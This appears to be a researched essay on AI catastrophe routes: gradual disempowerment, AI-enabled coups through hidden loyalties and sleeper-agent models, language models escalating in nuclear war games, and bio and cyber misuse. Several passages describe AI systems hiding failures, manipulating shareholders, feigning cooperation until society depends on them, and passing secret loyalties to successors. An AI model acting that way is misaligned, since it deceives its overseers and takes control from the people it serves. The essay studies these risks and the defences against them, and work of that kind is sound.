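Christiano used the phrase "going out with a whimper" for a gradual loss of human influence that starts with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make investors richer on paper than to give them real control over resources. AI trained by trial and error gets very good at reaching the measurable target. In time, police systems might reduce complaints by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Advisers might manipulate shareholders into thinking their profits had changed the world as they wanted. People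 would correct the early cases, but the systems would eventually become too complex for them to follow. A country that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

The fast part begins if some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well at first, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. A few might fail openly, as when an automated company steals its customers' money. The others would have reason to keep cooperating until society depended on AI too heavily to recover from a general breakdown. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could start a chain of failures in which the systems stopped cooperating and kept whatever they controlled. People might also lose control without a visible disaster, for example if generals gave an order one day and nothing happened.

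Christiano's story shows how gradual disempowerment could make a takeover easier. If a society had already automated its army and power stations, an AI that wanted power might only have to stop obeying, whereas it would have to fight if people still ran them. Preventing a gradual loss of control would therefore also help protect against a sudden takeover, even if Davidson is right that gradual loss alone is unlikely to disempower everyone.

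### Jobs, taxes and delegation so far

Employment figures are a weak early test of whether people are losing influence to AI. A fall in hiring can have other causes, such as high interest rates. Even if AI is the cause, people who lose their jobs don't immediately lose their votes, and many find other work. Steady employment isn't very reassuring either, because AI could replace people abruptly after years of little visible change.

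*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of companies that use people and AI, shows how steady progress in AI can displace human workers either gradually or suddenly. In one case, companies mix human and AI workers and reduce the human share little by little. In the other, each company is either all human or all machine, and the human companies disappear once machine production becomes cheaper. For example, if a human company could make a product for $10, and a machine company's cost started at $14 and fell by $1 a year, employment figures would not change for four years, and the human companies would go out of business in the fifth. The model doesn't establish which case describes the real economy, and the answer may differ between industries.

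Tax revenue is a more direct test of whether states still need their people. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when ordinary countries' revenue starts to look like that of oil states. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and most of those companies still depended on human workers. By this measure, the intelligence curse had not begun. But the figure is from the year ChatGPT came out, so it is a baseline and doesn't measure the effects of later AI.

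How people delegate to AI is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-life language model use, warns against treating every case of deference as a loss of power. Someone who lets a chatbot choose a hotel may have lost nothing, but someone who lets it decide whether to end a marriage may come to act against their own values. The study links these individual cases to Kulveit and colleagues' argument through competition at work. People will probably compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those colleagues are faster but let the AI's values into their work, employers may still prefer them, and a growing amount of important work will reflect values that nobody in the company chose.

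Conversation records can show when a chatbot has too much influence over its user, but not whether a company could still change course against its AI's advice or a ministry could still run a service without AI. To test that, the company would have to overrule its AI on something important, and the ministry would have to switch its AI off for a while. Both tests would become harder to carry out as the organizations came to depend on AI.

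## People using AI to seize power

An AI that does exactly what it is told can still cause a catastrophe if the person giving the orders is trying to seize power. Unlike gradual disempowerment, an AI-enabled human takeover requires people to plot it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power. Davidson considers this much more likely than gradual disempowerment. The paper considers AI systems, which did not exist when it was written, that outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

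### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers in these countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation matters because an officer who might join a winning coup will stay out of one that looks likely to fail.

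Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If machines that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%. Even a partly automated army could be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

A leader can also dismantle democracy from inside the government, which depends more on officials than on soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax office that can investigate only a few people each year could use AI to investigate every journalist who criticises the president. AI could also replace electoral commission staff, who might refuse to falsify a result or might tell the press about the attempt.

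### Machines loyal to the leader

The simplest route is for a leader to get AI systems that openly put his orders first. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so he can plausibly justify asking for this. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Some of the robots therefore obey when he gives an illegal order, which could happen even if nobody involved in buying them was planning a coup.

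Telling the robots to put the law first would help, but a president and a court may disagree about what is legal. The robots could defer to a committee of judges, but then the committee could use them to take power. Today, the army would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. Robots would need some of the same judgement, but military leaders may not want to buy robots that decide for themselves which orders are legal.

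### Hidden loyalties

An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the likeliest culprit, and describes a plot that could run as follows:

1. The company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey its chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI.
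3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The armed forces use the company's AI to design or control their weapons, and it passes their safety tests.
5. The chief executive orders the weapons to seize the capital.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and training a model to do it took a lot of technical work. A chief executive who wanted to use such a model to seize power would have needed help from engineers, any of whom could have reported him. This becomes much easier once AI does the engineering, because he no longer needs their help.

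Whether a plot that relies on an AI's hidden loyalty would succeed depends on the auditors. If their own AI is much weaker than the company's, they may miss a loyalty that the company's AI has carefully hidden. They may also inspect too late, because an army inspects the systems it buys, and the loyalty may have entered the company's internal systems several generations earlier.

One simple defence is to have several people review all the code used to build a model. The company can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. This would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty that was already in the model when the company computed the fingerprint.

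### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Someone who controlled far better AI than everyone else could attempt a coup even if the government had no robot soldiers. Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the most capable AI. Training costs are rising, which leaves fewer companies able to compete, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead. A government might also merge the leading projects for national security. Inside each project, AI could replace the researchers who now work with the newest models. Companies would have good reasons to keep dangerous models from the public and most of their staff, but a chief executive or president might demand an exemption.

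That person could command an enormous workforce. Karnofsky estimated 300 million copies of a human-level AI. Forethought suggests that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The copies could design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm. They could also hack the army's existing robots. If one company's AI had designed most of those robots, many might share the same flaws.

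In another scenario, which requires no robots, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of a country's officers rely on. The adviser tells all these officers at once that the coup has wide support and has effectively succeeded. Officers who would have resisted decide it is too late, which helps make the advice true. This would be cheaper than building a secret army, but officers could phone one another to check.

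In November 2026, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimated how likely various people are to succeed in using AI to seize power. In its estimate, presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of the danger. The danger is greatest if an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or if a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a top AI company, combining command of the army with the company's AI. The routes led by company bosses come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government would probably notice the threat and could stop it.

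Across all the routes, nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will rule the future, if someone builds superintelligence this century and it reliably obeys its controllers. Someone who saw a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the risk from such cases at about 12%. The estimates rest largely on gut feeling, so the reasons for ranking the routes are more useful than the numbers.

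### Why such a regime might last

Dictatorships can fall when the ruler's supporters desert him, when the public revolts or when he dies without a clear successor. In September 2025, Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms and set off a nationwide uprising of young people. The protests forced a change of government, according to EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), the Economist Group's annual rating of 167 countries and territories.

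AI could protect a ruler from protests, strikes and coups. Protesters can't persuade a robot to change sides, and a strike achieves little if machines do the work. The ruler could even replace the allies who helped him take power, leaving nobody close enough to overthrow him. After his death, AI systems could go on pursuing his goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

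Authoritarian rule is already hard to escape. Since its index began in 2006, EIU has moved only seven countries up from "authoritarian" to "hybrid regime", the next category, and has moved 13 down from "hybrid regime" to "authoritarian". AI would make escape harder still, but not "infinitely" harder. The ruler's heirs could fight over control of the machines, or a foreign power could attack the machines. The machines also might not be loyal to the ruler. Forethought warns that a coup using secretly misaligned AI might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

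A lasting dictatorship in one country would be terrible for the people who lived there, but it would not be an existential catastrophe while the rest of the world remained free. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentrated power amounts to permanent disempowerment only if nobody can correct it. This would most plausibly happen if the regime, or the country it rules, came to dominate every other country.

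### One state over the rest

Some experts expect that the first state or company to build superintelligence will gain that kind of dominance. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI takes over AI research, and the leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and cyberattacks that can disable its rivals' defences with little loss to itself. It can force them, by threat or attack, to close their AI programmes, and it can maintain an "unassailable world order".

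The doctrine depends on two large assumptions. Amadori and colleagues describe two rival schools of thought, each of which rejects one of them. According to the extinction doctrine, the winner could not control its superintelligence, so everybody would lose the race. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without letting any state overpower the others.

A small lead in AI doesn't automatically become a decisive one. Suppose two countries each double the ability of their AI every six months, and one is three months ahead. The leader will stay three months ahead, with AI about 1.4 times as capable. The ratio grows only if the leader improves faster, which could happen if better AI keeps shortening the time to the next doubling. The leader would also have to stop its rival from stealing its models. Christiano's remark that unsophisticated actors had got inside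 OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems suggests this would be difficult.

Dominance might not require force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading country or company could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. It could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape international rules in its own favour while it still had the influence. Other countries might not consider any single step worth fighting over.

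The winning country's citizens might not be safe. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overthrows the government that paid for it. An engineer or a foreign hacker could prepare one by planting a hidden way to take command of the system. A democracy could therefore win the race and then fall to a coup, whose leaders would inherit its power over the rest of the world. Of the ways people could use AI to seize power, this combination of a coup and world dominance most clearly qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

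### A forecast for eight democracies

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked a panel of AI experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

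Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay at about two. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian, for a total of four or more, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more. If the eight countries faced equal and independent risks, the 25% figure would mean that each had about a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian.

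That forecast is striking because EIU classifies a country as authoritarian only if it scores 4 or lower out of 10. The United States scored 7.65 in 2025, down 0.2 from 2024. At that rate, it would not reach 4 until about 2043. EIU credits American courts with limiting the fall in 2025, and would be surprised if the country dropped even to a hybrid regime. It also finds that full democracies, its top category, are extremely stable. The experts who predicted more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

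A forecast based on the V-Dem Institute's democracy index might also have come out differently. That index's rating of the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 out of 1 in 2025, its lowest since 1965, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*.

The question doesn't measure the chance of an AI-enabled takeover. A country that became authoritarian would count even if the reasons were unrelated to AI or it recovered its democracy in 2045. A small group could also seize control of China without changing the total, because China already counts as authoritarian. The question also gives all eight democracies equal weight. If only the United States fell, the total would be three and the 25% outcome would not have happened, yet a dictator in charge of the leading American AI companies would be far more dangerous to the world than new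 autocrats in Italy and Canada.

### Rival AI, courts and armies

The most obvious objection is that other people will have powerful AI too. A company that tried to seize power would face competitors with similar models, and a state would face other states. Ordinary citizens could benefit as well. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which people use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements.

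This is a good reason to doubt that a company could take over alone while its rivals are close behind. It applies less to a president, whose advantage is legal command of the army. Competing AI companies couldn't stop robot soldiers that put his orders first unless their own systems controlled some of the robots. Page's fact-checkers would help voters notice an attack on democracy early, but wouldn't help much once the president could ignore an election. Spreading powerful AI widely is also risky, since some people may use it to attack others.

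Courts and armies can adapt before the danger arrives. Generals don't want to lose control of their weapons, and they test new ones carefully. Forethought recommends dividing command of military robots among many officers, or requiring several people to approve a large operation. Armies should buy from several suppliers that use different AI companies' systems, so that a hidden loyalty in one system couldn't give someone control of the whole force. A stricter proposal would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising.

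A determined leader could try to cancel these rules, especially during a war, when caution looks like weakness. But many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power wouldn't work for years to create one, so even imperfect rules could prevent some coups. Leaders also don't know who will be in a position to seize power later, which gives them a selfish reason to support the rules now. The rules are most likely to work if they are in place before any single leader could benefit from removing them.

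### When protection against one danger increases another

Some measures against misaligned AI would make a human takeover easier. The clearest example is merging the leading AI projects into one. A single project wouldn't have to race domestic competitors, and it could spend more on safety and guard its models better. But it would give a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI, and nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check theirs.

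Suppose merging the projects would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raise the risk of a human takeover from 3% to 8%. The combined risk would rise slightly, from 13% to 14%. If the risk of an AI takeover started at 20% and fell by the same proportion, the merger would instead lower the combined risk, removing eight percentage points and adding five. People who agree about coups can therefore disagree about centralisation because they disagree about alignment. Forethought opposes centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, in which case it wants the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

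Obedience creates a similar problem, because military AI would sometimes have to refuse an order from its lawful commander to prevent a coup, whereas people who fear misaligned AI want machines that humans can always correct. The two aims are compatible if the AI may refuse to act, such as by declining to surround the parliament, but never resists being switched off. Forethought suggests building a remote off switch into autonomous weapons that works whatever the AI has learned. However, a president with sole control of the switch could disable robots defending the parliament against him.

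In a 2026 survey, leaders in AI safety asked for more work on AI-enabled takeovers, and some of that work would also help against misaligned AI. An audit that can find a hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also find a goal that the AI acquired by accident in training. Strict limits on who can alter a model make it harder for an executive to corrupt it and for a misaligned AI to tamper with its successor.

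## War and deliberate mass harm

People can use obedient AI to kill as well as to rule, and AI can also help start a war nobody wanted. This danger comes closest to the films with nuclear weapons. Governments have found it fairly easy to reject letting AI launch these weapons on its own, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). But armed forces are adopting AI for more routine jobs, such as processing data and advising commanders, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that talk of Terminators can obscure these uses.

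The retired American general Jack Shanahan argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the worst nuclear risks may come from AI that has no authority to launch but shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp described nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. That is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear war could grow out of a conventional one in which AI was already shaping what leaders knew.

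### Three routes to war without a rebellious machine

AI could leave leaders less time to decide. An army that can plan its next strike in minutes puts pressure on its enemy to respond just as quickly. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may choose from a menu of options generated by an algorithm and overlook more creative ones, such as a private offer to the other side. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that AI improves strategic warning. If software analyses radar data ten minutes sooner, a president gains ten minutes to think, unless he fears that the enemy will strike in that time.

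Leaders may also trust a false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People often trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. An officer with a more impressive machine might therefore find it harder to dismiss a false alarm.

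Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack is one in a million on an ordinary day, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms will be false. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, an alarm is about as likely to be true as false. Leaders would then have more reason to trust an alarm and would be much more ready to fire, but about half the alarms would still be false.

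Fear of losing its nuclear weapons could lead a country to start a war even if every warning of attack were accurate. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. If a country hides 100 missiles on trucks and its rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, about ten would survive. If AI that analyses satellite images raised that chance to 99%, only about one would. A government that expected this to happen soon would have a reason to launch at the first sign of attack, or to fight while it still could. It might do so even if the rival had no plan to attack and the AI was much less effective than feared.

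A conventional attack on sites connected with nuclear weapons could also provoke nuclear retaliation. Kimball writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a single case is weak evidence of what would happen after another attack.

Deterrence gives governments a reason to build something like Skynet. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a border province may not be believed, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A machine that launches automatically makes the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way. But the threat is more believable because the leader gives up the ability to change his mind, which he would need after a false alarm.

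### Language models in charge of countries

Several experiments have put language models in the place of national leaders. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran 150 simulations with five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no attack.

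All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 escalated most. On a scale that gave 60 points for a nuclear strike and minus 2 for a peaceful step, its average score in the neutral situation rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks in the neutral situation were distributed as follows:

| Model | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions | Average number per simulation |
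|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5's small share works out to more than one nuclear attack every two simulated weeks. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." It was a raw model without safety training, and companies did not offer such models to ordinary customers.

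*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving way. After one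 side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches against the other models. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was cautious.

### From a game to advice for a government

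Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggressiveness, and a side that gained enough territory won. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. A model that turned to nuclear weapons may simply have been trying to win the game or acting out the role it was given.

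A different kind of test produced far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country and the wording and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

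Both studies included GPT-5.2. Their results differ partly because a game has many points at which a nuclear weapon could be used. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The actual figure was 95%, so the rules, the deadlines and the rival's behaviour probably explain much of the remaining difference.

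The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, but only 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

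Wording and language also affect how models respond. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion.

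In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. When they added fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging for careful users, but it also suggests that a careless or aggressive instruction could make a model escalate more.

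A real government's system would have its own instructions and secret documents, and officials could question or ignore its advice. So we can't use these experiments to estimate how often AI would persuade a president to wage nuclear war. But they are a good reason for a president to ask the same question several times, in different words, before taking the answer seriously.

### Who controls the launch

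Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States agreed on this principle in November 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that after the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this understanding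 will work.

None of this is a binding treaty, and older treaties are disappearing. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House is still hopeful that nuclear powers could agree on AI more easily than on other nuclear questions. Armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so an agreement would not become obsolete as quickly as the latest AI model.

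Governments also haven't agreed on what human control means. A human "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before the machine can take it, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. Even requiring approval would not prevent every disaster, because a president who has four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have no way to check whether it is sound.

A ban on automatic launch would therefore stop Skynet but leave the other three routes to war open. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to formally commit to human control and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That change would probably help most against false alarms, because a country that can safely wait a day before responding doesn't have to trust its first warning.

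### Biological and cyber weapons

AI could also help a small group kill on a scale that once required a state. The main concern is that many more people would have this ability. Suppose one person in ten million would kill as many people as possible if they could. If only 10,000 specialists had the ability, the chance that any of them was such a person would be about 0.1%. If AI gave it to ten million people, we should expect about one of them to be such a person.

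AI can explain research and answer questions that a novice would otherwise have to ask an expert. But biological weapons also require materials, equipment and practical skill, and the attacker has to avoid attracting attention. In the 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Advice from AI might have corrected some of the sect's mistakes, but it would not have removed every obstacle.

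Official and company assessments express concern but also uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This does not show that the models would provide such help. The report also notes that it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold attackers back. The most realistic test would be to let novices try to build a weapon, but nobody should do that, so companies have to test safer parts of the task and estimate the rest.

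Safeguards inside a model work best while its maker controls access to it. Axios points out that some powerful models are free to download, and Rivera and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training is easy to undo. Society therefore also needs protections that don't depend on the model, such as checks on who buys dangerous materials and systems for spotting outbreaks early. Axios mentions a report by the research organisation RAND that lists nine ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons.

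Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so AI can do much more of the work, which makes OpenAI's August announcement about "critical" cyber capabilities alarming. But defenders can use similar AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side will benefit more. Cyberattacks kill mostly indirectly, by cutting off power, water or hospital care, and engineers may be able to restore these before most people are in danger. An attack that interfered with nuclear warning systems could be much deadlier, because it might start a war.

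### From mass death to extinction

Killing billions of people would still fall far short of killing everyone. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. They would be scattered and might never rebuild an industrial civilisation, though they would have a chance to.

Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, especially in countries far from the fighting. The greatest danger to them would be smoke that blocked sunlight and ruined harvests around the world. An engineered pandemic could reach places that no one would bomb, because people would carry the disease there. But people in remote places could isolate themselves, and some of those infected might survive. In both cases, permanent collapse seems more plausible than extinction, and a disaster followed by recovery seems more plausible still.

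*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways war and deliberate mass harm could kill almost everyone. In one scenario, countries automate their industries and trade less, so they have less to lose from war. They replace soldiers with millions of drones and program them to attack whenever an enemy crosses a certain line. One crossing triggers a counterattack, which crosses another line. Leaders who try to stop the fighting look weak, and the machines go on fighting as people die out.

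This scenario removes one of the usual limits on war, because armies of drones don't run out of people. Automated defences could plausibly start a world war, but it is harder to see why they would kill nearly everyone. The drones would have to keep fighting after their governments had strong reasons to stop, and to kill people far from any disputed border.

In another of their scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly disease. It keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain for their safety, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The company doesn't want this outcome. This is a partial answer to the objection that hardly anyone wants to end the world, because a group could threaten mass death to get something else and then lose control of what it started. Critch and Tsimerman present these stories as possibilities to prevent and don't estimate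 how likely they are.

### What a smaller disaster could lead to

A war or pandemic that humanity survived could make other AI catastrophes more likely. A frightened public might accept emergency powers that a leader could use, with obedient AI, to stay in office permanently. Armed forces that had lost many soldiers might replace them with machines without fully testing them. More weapons would then be under computer control with fewer people watching them, which a misaligned AI could exploit to gain power. Hostile governments would also find it harder to agree on limits for AI, even if each feared losing control of it.

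A disaster could also make AI safer, at least for a while. A war that destroyed chip factories and data centres would delay the most advanced systems, and a failed biological attack might persuade governments to adopt controls they had resisted. The public reaction would depend largely on what people blamed. They might demand that humans take back control after a war caused by a machine's false alarm, but demand that machines be given more control after a war lost because the enemy's machines were faster.

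## Whether a powerful AI would leave Earth or leave people alone

Instead of starting a war, coup or takeover, a powerful AI might leave Earth, or stay and take no interest in people. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, expects most advanced AIs to leave. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he writes that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and that it offers far more resources than Earth's thin layer of life, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He thinks some AIs would remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it.

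Schmidhuber also expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another, as frogs are in other frogs. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that people are smarter than ants and have not set out to kill them all.

### Avoidance and indifference among animals

The best case for hoping that a powerful AI would leave people alone comes from biology, where very unequal species seldom fight until one of them is gone. A swimmer who meets a jellyfish usually swims away, since that is easier than killing it, and people ignore plankton altogether. If a powerful AI treated people the same way, extermination would be rare.

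We can't tell from an AI's ability alone whether it would attack people. AI could become much better at killing people than people are at killing jellyfish, but greater ability would also make people easier to avoid. Suppose driving people out of a region would take an AI 100 units of effort, while building its power stations somewhere else would take 20. If the AI became ten times as capable, those figures might fall to 10 and 2, and avoidance would still be the better choice. An AI that needed electricity could seize the grid, but it could also invent a better source of energy, or share the grid to avoid a long fight.

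This is a good point about ability, but the animal examples are weaker evidence than they look. Most species ignore each other because they don't need the same things, but people and AI would depend on the same power stations, and people might be able to switch the AI off. Where humans have wanted the land that other species live on, indifference has often been deadly. A logging company has nothing against the frogs in a rainforest, but its bulldozers destroy more of their habitat than a village could with axes. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another to rival it, a threat that jellyfish don't pose to humans.

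### Why an AI would start on Earth

An AI might want to leave Earth, but almost everything it needs is here today, including power stations, chip factories and launch sites. Companies have begun to put computers in orbit, and *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that satellite-based computing may arrive by 2027. China already operates 12 computing satellites and has run a language model in orbit, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

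Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centres to supply a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, though it thinks they could make up much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. But launching equipment costs about $1,500 per kilogram, and Forethought estimates that the price would have to fall to about $100 before orbital data centres could compete on cost.

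Orbital data centres are hard to repair. Forethought assumes in its model that one loses about 9% of its computing power each year as parts fail. At that rate, it would have 62% left after five years and less than a tenth after 25. An AI running on such satellites would need deliveries from Earth until it could make its own chips in space. To leave for good, it would have to run and expand its own power supply, chip production and machines without human labour.

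These forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy first. A superintelligence might build industry in space much faster, but it would still have to start with the mines and factories on Earth. That is dangerous for people even if the AI plans to live elsewhere. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would most easily get them by extracting Earth's resources first, which could make the planet uninhabitable.

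### Using Earth and space at once

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that an AI would have to choose between Earth and space. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them and hardly anyone wants them dead. Humans have plenty of land, but they can keep it and take the chimpanzees' forests too. Similarly, an AI could mine both the asteroids and the Earth.

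An AI with modest goals might not need the resources of both Earth and space. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with many goals needs only one that it can never fully satisfy. Even an AI that only wanted to keep a particular car red could use extra energy to make sure nobody painted it blue. This assumes the AI would pursue even tiny gains in certainty. People often stop when something is good enough, and some AIs might do the same.

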